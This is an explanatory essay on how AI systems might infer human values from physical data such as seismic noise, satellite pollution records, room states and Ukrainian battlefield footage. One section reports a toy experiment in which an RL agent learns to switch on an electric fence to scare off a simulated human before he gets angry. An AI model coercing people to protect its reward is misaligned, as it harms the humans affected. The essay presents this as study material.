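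So the quantum AI could represent human values in the sense that they would be somewhere in its simulation of human brains. Making the AI pursue those values would be much harder, because someone would have to find them among an immense number of physical details and connect them to its goal. Yudkowsky also doubts that present training methods can reliably give an AI any goal its builders intend, even if it has suitable concepts, and Wentworth agrees. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) outlines his plan, which is to understand AI systems well enough to find a good target among a system's internal concepts, and then redirect the system towards it.

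A learner that had seen only natural measurements would be worse off than the quantum AI, which has a complete simulation of every person, whereas a weather model has air temperatures averaged over whole cities. Someone who followed Wentworth's plan and searched the weather model for a concept of kindness would probably find nothing to redirect the model towards. Lacking human concepts could also slow such a system down. One reader pointed out that an AI that could not grasp them could not learn from our science books, and would have to work out much of science for itself.

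### Whether different models converge

The opposing case is that models tend towards the same picture of reality whatever they train on. Huh and colleagues called this the platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. On this view, photographs, text and measurements all reflect one reality, and better models represent it more closely. Huh and colleagues expect this because a model that has to do many tasks needs to capture more about the world, a larger model is more likely to find the best way of doing so, and neural networks tend to favour simple solutions. In 2026, Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker version, named after Aristotle, which predicts only that models will agree about which things are similar to each other.

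Astronomy offers a good test because different instruments can observe the same galaxies, and astronomers independently know a lot about them. Borrell and colleagues and Duraphe and colleagues both compared pairs of models by listing each galaxy's neighbours in each model, usually the ten galaxies that the model represents most similarly to it, and counting how many appeared on both lists. If four of the ten match, the score is 0.4. The researchers then subtracted the score expected by chance.

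Borrell and colleagues found that models with more information about physics also tended to place more of the same galaxies near each other, even when one model represented images and another represented spectra, which measure how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. The overall similarity between the models' representations did not follow this pattern. The researchers concluded that the evidence favours the Aristotelian version.

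Duraphe and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the earlier study, asked the stricter question of whether, when two models agree about neighbours, a formula that reads a physical property from one also works on the other. They examined 36 models across several surveys and found significant agreement about neighbours in all 139 comparisons. They then tested redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe, which indicates the galaxy's distance.

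| Where the formula was used | Result for redshift |
|---|---|
| On the survey it was fitted to | Explained about half of the variation on average |
| On the other survey | Did worse than guessing the average redshift every time |

A Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit thermometer can show how both results are possible. They agree perfectly about which days were similar. But people who applied the Celsius rule "wear a coat below 15" to the Fahrenheit reading would go out in the snow at 30°F without a coat.

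Anyone with readings from both thermometers on the same days can easily convert between the scales. Duraphe and colleagues deliberately ruled out such a conversion, so their result doesn't show that the models lack the information. They also found that a fitted translation between images and spectra made it easier to match observations of the same galaxy. Fitting a translation requires examples that both systems have seen, and surveys provide plenty of shared galaxies. But a weather model and a person who wants it to be considerate share no examples of considerate behaviour.

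Most of the evidence for convergence also comes from models trained on similar data. Nine of the eleven families that Borrell and colleagues tested had learned from ordinary pictures or videos, in some cases with text. Their agreement might reflect the structure of the world, or the habits of people with cameras, who photograph things of a certain size from about head height. The comparisons with models trained on galaxy images and spectra are more relevant to a learner that has never seen human data, but there are only two such families. Once Duraphe and colleagues had accounted for other differences between the models, they found that larger models did not agree more strongly, which counts against the idea that scale alone makes models converge.

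Models could converge completely in how they represent the world and still differ in what they try to do in it. A shepherd and a wolf both need to recognise a sheep, tell a weak one from a strong one and predict which way the flock will run. As they get better at this, their concepts of sheep may become more alike, but the wolf will still try to eat the sheep that the shepherd is protecting.

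## Physical traces of what people wanted

Seismologists install seismometers to record earthquakes, but the ground under a city also shakes when people drive, run trains and dig up roads. Some values in a city's seismic record would have been different if people had wanted to stay at home, so the record is mixed data, even though it has no column for people's choices like the brake column in a car log. In early 2020, governments around the world told people to stay at home because of COVID-19, and seismometers recorded the change in vibration when people did.

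### The quiet of 2020

Lecocq, Hicks and colleagues (2020), in *Global quieting of high-frequency seismic noise due to COVID-19 pandemic lockdown measures*, collected recordings from 337 seismic stations, 268 of which had usable data. At 185 of them, the ground became markedly quieter during the local lockdown. The researchers looked at vibrations between 4 and 14 hertz. As Lecocq explained to Science News (2020), oceans and weather affect slower vibrations more, and sediments absorb faster ones more easily. The quiet began in China in late January and had spread to much of the world by April. Between March and May the global median noise level fell by as much as 50%, although that median covers only the 185 stations that had shown a drop.

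| Place | What the seismometers recorded | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 33% less noise after lockdown | Less traffic, though a microphone by a main road recorded an even larger drop |
| Barbados | About 45% less noise after lockdown, with the fall starting one to two weeks before the curfew | Tourists flying home early |
| Schools and universities in Boston, Michigan and Cornwall | 20% less noise than in the school holidays | The surrounding streets were quiet too |
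| Auckland, 380 metres underground | Half the noise | Less activity in the city above |

The noise also rose and fell with phone data on people's movements, with correlations above 0.9 for many kinds of destination, where 1 would be a perfect match. Seismic noise is therefore a good measure of how active people are, and Lecocq and colleagues point out that it raises fewer privacy concerns than tracking phones.

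But the noise record contains very little about people's reasons. Different reasons leave the same record, as with the drivers who slow down at a junction. Fear of the virus, police checks and disapproving neighbours all produce a quiet street. A news article from UC Santa Barbara quotes a researcher, Eilon, who said the noise showed New Yorkers taking the pandemic "more and more seriously". The noise would have fallen just as far if they had thought the danger was exaggerated but their offices had been closed.

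Timing can narrow down the reasons a little. In Barbados, the fall began before the curfew, so the curfew can't explain it. *Two-step seismic noise reduction caused by COVID-19 induced reduction in social activity* (Yabe, Imanishi and Nishida, 2020) reports that noise in Tokyo at 20 to 40 hertz first dropped at the beginning of March. The prime minister asked schools to close at that time, but social activity in general had not yet fallen much. This suggests that schools complied, but it doesn't show whether teachers or parents agreed with the request.

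### Days of rest

Air pollution can show which day of the week a city rests. Burning fuel releases nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can detect by how it absorbs light. Stavrakou, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Satellite evidence for changes in the NO2 weekly cycle over large cities*, examined 13 years of satellite measurements over 274 cities. In 115 of them, nitrogen dioxide levels were significantly lower on one day of the week, and in 112 of those that day was a traditional day of rest: Sunday in 84 cities, Friday in 20 and Saturday in 8.

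In São Paulo, the nitrogen dioxide level on Sundays was 62% of the weekly average. In Mecca it was 75% on Fridays, and in Jerusalem it was 77% on Saturdays. Large Chinese cities had plenty of nitrogen dioxide but no significant weekly minimum, and averaged 97% on Sundays. Morocco, Turkey, Lebanon and Pakistan are mostly Muslim but have a Monday-to-Friday working week. Their cities were cleanest on Sundays, so the pollution there follows the working week rather than the main day of prayer.

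A learner could use these measurements to work out when people in each city rest, but it would have trouble working out why. *On the weekly cycle of atmospheric ammonia over European agricultural hotspots* attributes such cycles to labour laws, religious practice or both. The measurements also don't show whether shopkeepers approve of closing, because the air is equally clean either way.

The size of the weekly dip can also mislead. Between 2005–2007 and 2015–2017, the average Sunday level in American cities rose from 72% to 88% of the weekly average. Stavrakou and colleagues found that this happened because emissions had fallen on every day of the week, so a larger share of the gas over each city came from elsewhere. A learner might instead conclude that Americans were giving up their day off. Suppose a city's own traffic adds 80 units of pollution on a weekday and 50 on a Sunday, on top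 of 20 units that drift in from outside. The Sunday level is then 70% of the weekday level. If cleaner engines halve the city's own contribution, the figure becomes 75%, even though people drive as much as before.

### The unbroken vase

Seismic noise and nitrogen dioxide are by-products that people mostly don't think about. Other traces reflect what people want more directly, because people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) presents an algorithm that infers a reward function from the way someone has left a room.

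In the main example of "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World", a woman called Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a fragile vase on the way. The robot has never seen Alice act, but she has been walking around the room and the vase is intact, which suggests that she took care to avoid it.

The more chances Alice has had to break the vase, the more strongly an intact vase suggests that she is careful. Suppose a careless person would knock it over on 20% of her trips across the room, and a careful one on 1%. After one trip, an intact vase raises the odds that Alice is careful by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. After ten trips the factor is 8.4. If the vase is on a high shelf where nobody could bump into it, the factor stays at 1 however long she has lived there. The carpet also provides no evidence about whether she likes walking on it, because it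 would look the same either way.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of what the person did. Shah and colleagues' robot has only the last moment of that record, so it has to consider everything that might have come before:

1. It starts with a guess at Alice's reward function, which gives a weight to each of several features, such as the number of broken vases or whether she is standing at a certain door.
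2. It works out how a noisily rational person with that reward function would behave.
3. It considers every sequence of moves that could have led to the present state, and calculates how probable each would be for such a person.
4. It changes the weights to make the present state more probable, and repeats the process.

The quantity it tries to increase is:

P(present state | reward function) = the sum of P(past | reward function) over every past that ends in the present state

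If people's reward function ignored vases, the vase would often have been broken before the robot arrived, so an intact vase is less likely under that function than under one that penalises broken vases. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the reward for following its instructions, with a weight that sets how much the instructions count.

### Five test rooms

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms divided into squares. They compared it with other methods, including a simple one in which the robot followed its instructions while trying to leave everything else unchanged.

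| Room | Evidence about Alice | Robot that inferred her reward | Robot that avoided changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | The vase near her route is intact | Went round the vase | Went round the vase |
| Toy train | A train that breaks if stepped on is still running | Avoided the train | Broke the train immediately, which kept it in one place |
| Apples | A basket that was empty now contains two apples | Picked more apples, without any instructions | Did nothing |
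| Batteries | One of two batteries has gone and the train is running | Put the other battery in the train | Failed unless its instructions mentioned the train |
| Distant vase | A vase far from her route is intact | Broke the vase | Went round the vase |

The robot broke the distant vase because it could infer almost nothing from the fact that the vase was intact. Alice would have had no reason to go near the vase, so she would have left it intact whether or not she was careful. This happened only when the robot knew where Alice had started. When it treated every starting point as equally likely, it considered some pasts in which she would have had to go out of her way to spare the vase, and it then spared the vase too. The robot behaved better with less information, but partly because it credited Alice with care she had not needed to take.

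The algorithm also made a questionable inference in the batteries room, where it succeeded. It inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she didn't want batteries. These two explanations are nearly impossible to separate when the only way to keep the train running is to use up a battery. The robot still did the right thing, but a robot with the same inferred preferences might throw away spare batteries kept in a kitchen drawer.

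The robot also needs a rough idea of how long Alice has been there. If it overestimates the time, it still learns what to avoid, since an intact vase is then even stronger evidence that she avoids breaking it. But it gets worse at learning what to do, because two apples in a basket suggest that Alice wants apples if she has been there a few minutes, and that she hardly cares if she has been there all afternoon.

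Shah and colleagues aren't sure a robot should carry out tasks it has inferred this way, because it might do them instead of what Alice asked for. They suggest it could tell her about any conflict and ask what she wants.

### What would have happened anyway

All these results assume that the robot already knows how the room behaves, including what happens when nobody does anything. The robot gave no weight to the train's position because it knew that the train moves along the track by itself. Without that knowledge, it might have decided that Alice wanted the train by the window. Similarly, the apples in the basket are evidence of her wishes only because they couldn't have got there by themselves. Shah and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic but necessary when the robot sees only a single state, since it could not otherwise tell which features of the room people had created.

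*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed part of this assumption. The original algorithm had to consider every possible past, which is feasible for a grid of a few squares but not for a body with moving joints. The new version trains neural networks to guess the previous state from the current state and the action that led to it. It also learns its own features, so researchers don't have to list them.

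The algorithm simulates backwards from the present to a possible starting point, then forwards again using its current estimate of the reward function. If the estimate is that Alice likes breaking vases, she soon breaks the vase in the forward simulation. In the backward simulation the vase is intact, because it is intact now. The algorithm uses this difference to correct its estimate.

Lindner and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated bodies that had to balance, run or hop, using programs that already had the relevant skill in place of people. Given a single moment of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, including the speeds of its joints, the algorithm learned to balance in much the same way, although it sometimes fell over. It reached about 35% of the score of a program trained on the true reward when it was given one moment of running forwards, and 52% when it was given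 ten.

A much simpler method rewarded the cheetah for resembling the observed moment. Given one moment of running backwards, it scored more than twice as well as reconstructing the past, but it did not come close to reproducing the balancing. Reconstructing the past therefore seems to help most when a single pose does not show how the body got there.

The networks that infer the past learned from a simulator that the researchers supplied, so the algorithm did not have to solve the hardest part of the original problem, which is learning how the world behaves without people when people have always interfered with it. Lindner and colleagues also mention that a room may be messy only because its owner has been too busy to tidy it. Their algorithm assumes that one person produced the state, but in a shared kitchen, a sink full of dishes may be something none of the residents wanted.

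### An agent with a reason to notice

A system might also learn about people without anyone asking it to, if their moods affect how well it does. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) tests this in a simple simulated world. An agent earns reward by pressing a button to collect apples. If it collects too many, a simulated human gets angry and starts taking apples away, which reduces the agent's reward. The agent can press another button to switch on an electric fence, which scares the human off but also lowers the reward for as long as it is on. The best strategy is to switch the fence on just before the human gets angry.

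Wichers trained agents by trial and error and recorded their activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an image of the scene. A second network then learned to predict from those numbers whether the human was content, meaning neither angry nor frightened away by the fence. It learned from only 50 labelled examples.

The results use AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a random moment when the human was content than to a random moment when the human wasn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1.

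| What the predictor received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations of an agent that lost reward when the human took apples | 0.93 |
| The most informative single activation in that agent | 0.88 |
| The image of the scene | 0.80 |
| Activations of an agent that lost nothing when the human took apples | 0.79 |
| Activations of a network trained only to compress and reconstruct the image | 0.60 |

With the image, the predictor would put about 20 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order. With the activations of the agent that could lose something when the human was angry, it would get only about 7 wrong. The agent worked from the same kind of image, so it probably had no extra information about the human, but it had organised the information so that the predictor could learn to find it from 50 examples. This advantage disappeared when the agent lost nothing from the human's anger.

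The network that reconstructed images is the most like a weather model of these, because nothing it did had consequences. Someone could count the apples in its reconstructions, but its activations were the least useful for predicting the human's mood. So a detailed description of a scene doesn't necessarily make the people in it easy to understand.

This is a single experiment in a toy world, and the human was a simple program that got angry about apples. Choosing the settings for each predictor took another 100 labelled examples, and with thousands of labels, predicting from the image might have worked just as well. The agent had learned to recognise when the human was about to get angry, and it used this to decide when to switch on an electric fence. Wichers proposes instead using such a predictor as a reward function, so that an agent would try to keep people content, but leaves that for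 future work.

### Separating people from nature

A learner can use a physical trace to infer what people want only if it can tell which part of the trace people caused. Lecocq and colleagues could draw on a great deal of background knowledge to do this, including when each lockdown began, where the cities were and which vibrations usually come from the sea. On an uninhabited island near Auckland, a few peaks of noise remained during the lockdown, which they attributed to strong winds and high waves. A learner given only the waveforms would have to discover all this for itself.

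A seven-day cycle is one of the best clues to human influence, because hardly anything in nature repeats weekly. But *Opportunistic experiments to constrain aerosol effective radiative forcing* warns that chance can easily produce one high day and one low day out of seven. In short records, weather can create this kind of misleading pattern. When Stavrakou and colleagues used a single year of data from a newer satellite, 56 of 332 cities had their cleanest air on a day other than Friday, Saturday or Sunday. In the 13-year record, this was true of only 3 of the 115 cities with a significant minimum. *TROPOMI NO2 in the United States* found that Sunday NO2 levels were 24% below weekday levels, which chance could not plausibly explain, but it could not rule out chance as the reason Tuesdays were 2.5% above a typical weekday.

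A model of the atmosphere can also help separate changes in human emissions from the effects of weather. Stavrakou and colleagues calculated nitrogen dioxide levels over American cities, using reconstructed weather from ECMWF and two assumed weekly patterns of emissions. The calculated Sunday levels were 75% and 82% of the weekly average, and the satellites measured 79%. Someone who knows how wind and sunlight affect the gas can estimate how much less people emitted on Sundays. A learner that understands nature better can more precisely identify what natural processes don't explain.

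The remaining human effects can still be ones nobody wanted. People's commutes add nitrogen dioxide to the air every weekday, but that isn't why they drive. A learner that treated each human effect as a goal might infer that people like polluted air on weekdays, much as Shah and colleagues' robot inferred that Alice disliked batteries. To avoid this mistake, it would need information about what else people could have done and what they would have had to give up to do it, which satellites don't measure.

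Separating human causes from natural ones also leaves out things that people want but never had to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen. Everyone wants breathable air, but the atmosphere contains oxygen in spite of human activity, so their algorithm would not infer that anyone wants it. They consider this a minor problem for a household robot, but potentially an important one for a more capable system.

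## Battlefield sensor feeds

A military drone films snow, trees and warm engines, as well as people trying not to be killed. Its operator chooses where to point the camera and whether to attack. An annotator then labels the video, and officials decide which clips developers may use. All of these people shape the footage, so it is mixed data with an unusually large number of contributors. Ukraine has the best-documented collection.

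### Ukraine opens its archive

In January 2026, about a week after becoming Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov announced that the country would let its allies train AI models on its combat data. The Independent's *Ukraine offers valuable wartime combat data to allies* reports that he called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries. On 12 March he announced that Ukraine had created a training platform. The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, a Reuters story, quotes him as saying the data included millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights.

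According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million annotated frames, mostly from DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to share information about the battlefield. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* adds that the data come from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors.

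Reports of the archive's size vary because they count different things. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, gives more than two million hours of footage, growing by over five terabytes a day. UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times article, mentions five million videos, but the ministry counts five million frames. At 25 frames a second, five million frames last about 56 hours. If they came from two million hours of footage, annotators have labelled about one frame in 36,000.

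On 24 August, Britain signed an AI partnership with Ukraine that included access to Avengers Labs. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes Britain as the platform's first foreign partner, although Ukraine had announced a similar data partnership with Germany in April. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine removes identifying details from the data, delays its release to protect soldiers still fighting, and does not let companies download it. Denmark joined on 18 November, according to *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026).

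The main use is recognising objects. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that a system trained on the data analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time. The ministry does not explain how it counted the targets the system missed. It also wants drones that need less continuous manual control, and its *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* lists forecasting enemy actions among the uses of AI. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, quotes a defence source who said Britain might also use the data to support decisions.

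Russia says it has a similar platform. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) quotes a Russian defence ministry statement that developers can use processed video from drones in combat, and reports that more than 40 organisations have joined. Sputnik is Russian state media, and no independent source has confirmed its account. UNIAN relays The New York Times' finding that Russia collects military data for AI, but it is unknown how Russia handles the data or whether it shares them with allies.

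### One clip, layer by layer

Suppose a drone's infrared camera films a man walking across a snowy field. He looks up, runs to a line of trees and lies down. The camera zooms in, stays on him for ten seconds and turns away. Later an annotator draws a box around him and labels it "infantry", and officials add the clip to a set of winter scenes.

| Layer | In this clip | Whose preferences it records | Would it have been different if they had wanted something else? |
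|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain and heat | Snow, trees, body warmth | Almost nobody's | Hardly |
| Movements of the person filmed | He runs and lies down | His own, under threat | Yes, but he had few options |
| Operator's actions | The camera follows him, then turns away | Mostly the commander's, partly the operator's | Yes, within the operator's orders |
| Label | "Infantry" | Those of whoever wrote the list of labels | Yes, if they had wanted other categories |
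| Selection | The clip is in the winter set | The ministry's and the developers' | Yes |

The first layer, the heat reading, is close to a natural measurement, because a living body is warmer than snow regardless of what people want. But people have changed much of what a battlefield camera records. According to an article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, Russian crews fit their tanks with cages, improvised armour and camouflage, so a model trained on older pictures may not recognise them. A tank's shape therefore gives some information about the threats its crew fears.

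The man's movements reveal little about him. According to UNITED24 Media, footage of this kind includes soldiers jumping and drivers swerving to avoid drones, which almost anyone would do, whatever else they wanted. If a man who believes in the war runs for cover 99% of the time and a man who longs to desert does so 98% of the time, seeing him run changes the odds between them by a factor of only about 1.01. His presence in the field is also weak evidence that he supports the war, since he may be a conscript. The footage would be more informative if he risked his own safety to go back for a wounded friend, but a learner still could not tell whether he acted from affection or because his unit expects it.

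The operator is doing a job, like the people who guided robot arms for a research team, and somebody else probably chose the field and the kind of target. The operator had more control over the last few seconds, but even a log of the controls wouldn't show why the camera turned away. The battery may have been low, the man may have disappeared among the trees, another unit may have been responsible for the area, or the man may have seemed injured.

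The label reflects the purpose of the list and has little to do with the annotator's wishes, since most annotators would have picked the same word from the same list. Every category the Ukrainian ministry names publicly is something its forces might attack, though its full list may be longer. A rescue service labelling the same frames might have used "alone", "exposed to cold" and "possibly injured".

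Selection then depends on what a developer wants to build. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian volunteer group that develops military technology, told CEPA that a company working on defences against Shahed attack drones needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds and none of tanks or trenches. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the Ukrainian industry also prefers small models trained on small, relevant datasets, because they run on cheap chips and are quick to update. A typical model is therefore not trained on most of what the cameras recorded, including most of what people did when nobody was attacking them.

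### What a model takes from each layer

The New York Times article, as UNIAN summarises it, says military systems need examples of how people fight, much as chatbots need examples of how people write. The comparison fits some systems better than others. A detector learns to reproduce the annotator's boxes and labels on images. It would learn the same thing from the clip of the man in the snow whether the operator attacked him or left him alone, because the label is "infantry" either way. A forecasting system would learn from the man's movements. Only a system trained to imitate the operator would learn when people attack, and it would copy their mistakes and crimes as well as their good judgement.

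Developers judge a detector by how often it raises a false alarm and how often it misses something. An executive whose company used the platform told the newspaper that his model's rate of false alarms in training was below 5%. The consequences depend on what the 5% is a percentage of. Suppose a town contains 20 soldiers and 980 civilians, and a detector finds all the soldiers. If it also marks 5% of the civilians as soldiers, it marks 49 civilians, who outnumber the soldiers it has found. If 5% of its alarms are false, it marks only one civilian. Either way, a plain count of errors gives a tree mistaken for a soldier the same weight as a farmer mistaken for one. Developers could give the second error far more weight, but they would have to decide to do so, and they could not learn from the images how much to add.

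### Points for strikes

Ukraine also assigns point values to some of its military priorities and adjusts the values as those priorities change. Under a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, drone units upload videos of their strikes, officials verify the videos and award points, and the units spend the points on drones and other equipment. The scheme is meant to get equipment to the units that use it best. The BBC reported in July 2025 that destroying a tank earned 40 points, damaging one earned 20, and destroying a multiple rocket launcher earned up to 50. By November 2025, according to the Guardian, the reward for killing an infantryman had risen from 6 points to 12, and capturing a soldier with the help of a drone earned 120.

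This is close to a written reward function, which is rare in records of human behaviour. A learner that had the list of rewards would not need to infer what the institution wanted. If it had only the videos, it could easily misread them. For example, if it found more attacks on infantry after the reward for infantry doubled, it might conclude that operators had become more ruthless, when only the reward had changed. Explaining a fall in Danish car sales by a sudden dislike of cars, and overlooking the tax, would be the same mistake.

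The reward for captures shows how an incentive can resemble a norm. A unit that cared only about points would attempt a capture rather than a killing whenever the capture was more than a tenth as likely to succeed. This might look like respect for the lives of soldiers who surrender. But according to the BBC, captures earn so much because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own captured soldiers. If the exchanges stopped, the reward might fall, but the legal duty to spare a surrendering soldier would not change.

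The scheme also affects what people do and what they record. Some soldiers complained to the BBC that, to earn more points, units claimed one another's strikes or hit vehicles that were already disabled. A learner that took each strike as evidence of military value would overestimate the value of attacking disabled vehicles. Units also have a reason to save and upload video of their strikes, since they need it to claim points. The published point values include none for calling off an attack.

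### What the law asks and the image leaves out

The law of armed conflict sets out norms that ought to govern these choices. Its main rules for attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine. Most of these rules depend on facts that a camera does not record.

| Rule | What it requires | What the image may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objects, and treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | Who the person is and how sure the attacker was |
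| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Both expectations |
| Precaution | Do everything feasible to check the target and limit civilian harm | What the attacker checked and what else was feasible |
| Protection of people out of the fight | Do not attack people who are surrendering or whom wounds have incapacitated | What they intend and how badly hurt they are |

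Proportionality is the hardest to recover because the law judges a commander by what he could reasonably have expected at the time. Two videos of a strike on a lorry beside a house could be identical even if the commanders had different information. In the first case, the commander had good evidence that the house was empty and the lorry was full of ammunition. In the second, he believed that a family was in the house and the lorry was carrying blankets. The first attack may be lawful and the second is not. Knowing the result of the strike would not settle the question either, because the harm can be greater or smaller than the commander had reason to expect.

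Restraint is difficult to interpret even when somebody writes it down. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, once held his fire when an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. By his own account, Orwell was a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his trench, but he also did not feel like shooting at a man in that state. The law would have allowed him to shoot. The philosopher Michael Walzer discusses this and similar cases in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). A drone video would show only a man running unharmed, and an archive of strikes would not include the episode. Even if it did, a learner might attribute Orwell's restraint to obedience to the law, pity or poor marksmanship, and his account suggests that pity and poor marksmanship each explain part of it.

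Surrender can be clearer, because the person surrendering wants others to see it. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up, and its operators spared him and guided him to their lines. The drone's video contains the request, the response and the outcome. The law also protects a man too badly wounded to gesture, but an infrared camera may show him much as it shows a man lying still to hide. The man among the trees could be either. The annotator's label, "infantry", would be accurate in both cases but would not record whether he is incapacitated, which determines whether anyone may lawfully attack him.

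Unlawful attacks can resemble lawful ones for the same reasons. In 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson, and that the attacks amounted to crimes against humanity. The commission examined hundreds of videos, but it also interviewed residents, who could explain who the victims were and what they had been doing. If a developer received only the videos, with every victim labelled as a target, the murders would look like successful strikes. There is no evidence that the Russian platform contains footage from Kherson, but nothing in the training procedure itself would detect it if it did.

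Little in the published terms of access addresses the problem. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which is not legally binding, calls for the safe and responsible use of AI in defence. Its principles cover safeguards for data, intellectual property and export controls, but it does not mention the law of armed conflict. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Ukraine mở kho hơn 5 triệu video chiến trường* reports that the licence has no separate clause on human rights, and that Ukrainian officials consider each recipient country responsible for its own army's compliance with treaties. Britain has the same duties under the Geneva Conventions whether or not the agreement repeats them, but those duties do not add any information about the law to the frames on which a British company trains a model.

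### Adding what is missing

An army could record much more than it does now. For each attack, commanders could log how many civilians they expected nearby, what they hoped to gain and which alternatives they rejected. Operators could log why they called off an attack. The army could keep any advice from military lawyers with the video, and annotators could label medics, civilians, and people who are wounded or surrendering.

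Some of these additions would take little effort and be very informative. When a camera turns away, for example, a low battery and concern for a civilian may be equally likely explanations, and one honest word from the operator would show which is right. Even a false log entry can be evidence of a norm. A commander who lies about having seen no civilians evidently knows that others expect him to have looked, which is close to what Bicchieri means by a normative expectation. A learner would still need some way to find out which entries were false, or it might learn that writing the sentence is what matters.

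Small drone units under fire have little time for paperwork, and soldiers who expect investigators to read their notes may leave out anything incriminating. Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but these reviews do not record the reasons for each attack. Labels for protected people would help only with enough varied examples, and footage of surrenders is much rarer than footage of tanks.

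In "Twenty Seconds to Comply" (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow explains why surrender would remain difficult to recognise even with good cameras. Surrendering means expressing an intention, and the meaning of a gesture depends on the situation. A raised arm can be a request for mercy, a signal to a friend or an attempt to keep one's balance. More labelled gestures would improve a detector's performance on common cases, but annotators would sometimes have to guess what the person intended, and the detector would learn their guesses.

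In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually follow the law better than soldiers do, because they need not act from fear or anger and can take risks to avoid shooting too soon. His design has a separate component, the "ethical governor", which blocks actions that break explicit rules. People would write the law into the robot, so it would not have to learn the law from recordings of combat. The governor would still need reliable information about who is a civilian and how much harm to expect, which the images leave out.

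The International Committee of the Red Cross opposes lethal autonomous systems without meaningful human control over targeting, according to DroneXL (2026), which adds that Ukraine's decision to open its data puts the country's programme under scrutiny. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the committee called for a ban on those that have unpredictable effects or target people, and for strict limits on the rest. One reason it gives is that the law of armed conflict places obligations on people, who must judge each attack in its circumstances. On that view, better labels could help a commander judge an attack, but the commander would still have the duty to judge it.

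"Crimes of Dispassion" (2023), by Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who study the ethics of war, argues that autonomous weapons can encourage systematic killing, in which people become objects to process and soldiers lose the habit of moral restraint. A box marked "infantry" treats a person as a type of object in a small way. Adding a box marked "surrendering" might save some lives, but Renic and Schwarz could still object that it sorts people like items. Their objection is strongest for systems that choose and attack people without supervision. UNIAN reports that most AI drones still need a person to confirm the target, but that both Russia and Ukraine have used small numbers of fully autonomous attack drones.

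The CEPA article acknowledges concerns about accountability and checking targets, but treats them as a reason to develop rules while armies are already using the technology, rather than to stop sharing data. Waiting also harms a country under attack. But annotators cannot easily add the reasons for decisions to old footage, because the commanders may have forgotten them or died. An army that wants its future systems to learn from lawful decisions has to start recording why people made them.

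### The same layers in civilian data

Britain is already trying out Ukrainian data away from the war, in a pilot project that combines it with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor. The government says the sensor is meant to protect military bases from "protestors and hostile actors". Such cables can pick up vibrations in the ground, but these would not distinguish a protester from a saboteur if both walk in much the same way, as they may. The law treats the two very differently. It may be reasonable to regard anyone approaching a base in a war zone as a possible enemy, but people approaching a British base may be there to protest, and a label that groups them with hostile actors would not reflect their right to do so.

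Other mixed data have similar layers, though the people are usually under less pressure. An unrecorded reason can matter just as much. If a hospital patient's heart stops and nobody tries to restart it, the monitor's trace would be the same whether the staff failed to notice or the patient had asked them not to intervene.

| Layer | Dashcam video | Hospital monitor | Satellite images of farmland |
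|---|---|---|---|
| Physical process | Daylight, rain, ice | Heartbeat, blood oxygen | Cloud, soil moisture, plant growth |
| People recorded | Other drivers and pedestrians, limited by traffic | The patient, who may move or pull off a sensor but chooses little else | Farmers, who choose crops and harvest dates within limits set by prices and subsidies |
| Person acting on the scene or directing the sensor | The driver, who steers and brakes | Staff, who set alarm limits and give drugs | The satellite's operator, who may choose where and when to take pictures |
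| Label | An insurer's "at fault" | A doctor's diagnosis, or a code chosen for billing | A crop type from a survey or a subsidy claim |
| Selection | Mostly crashes and hard braking | Mostly patients ill enough to need monitoring | Mostly cloudless days and regions that someone pays to map |

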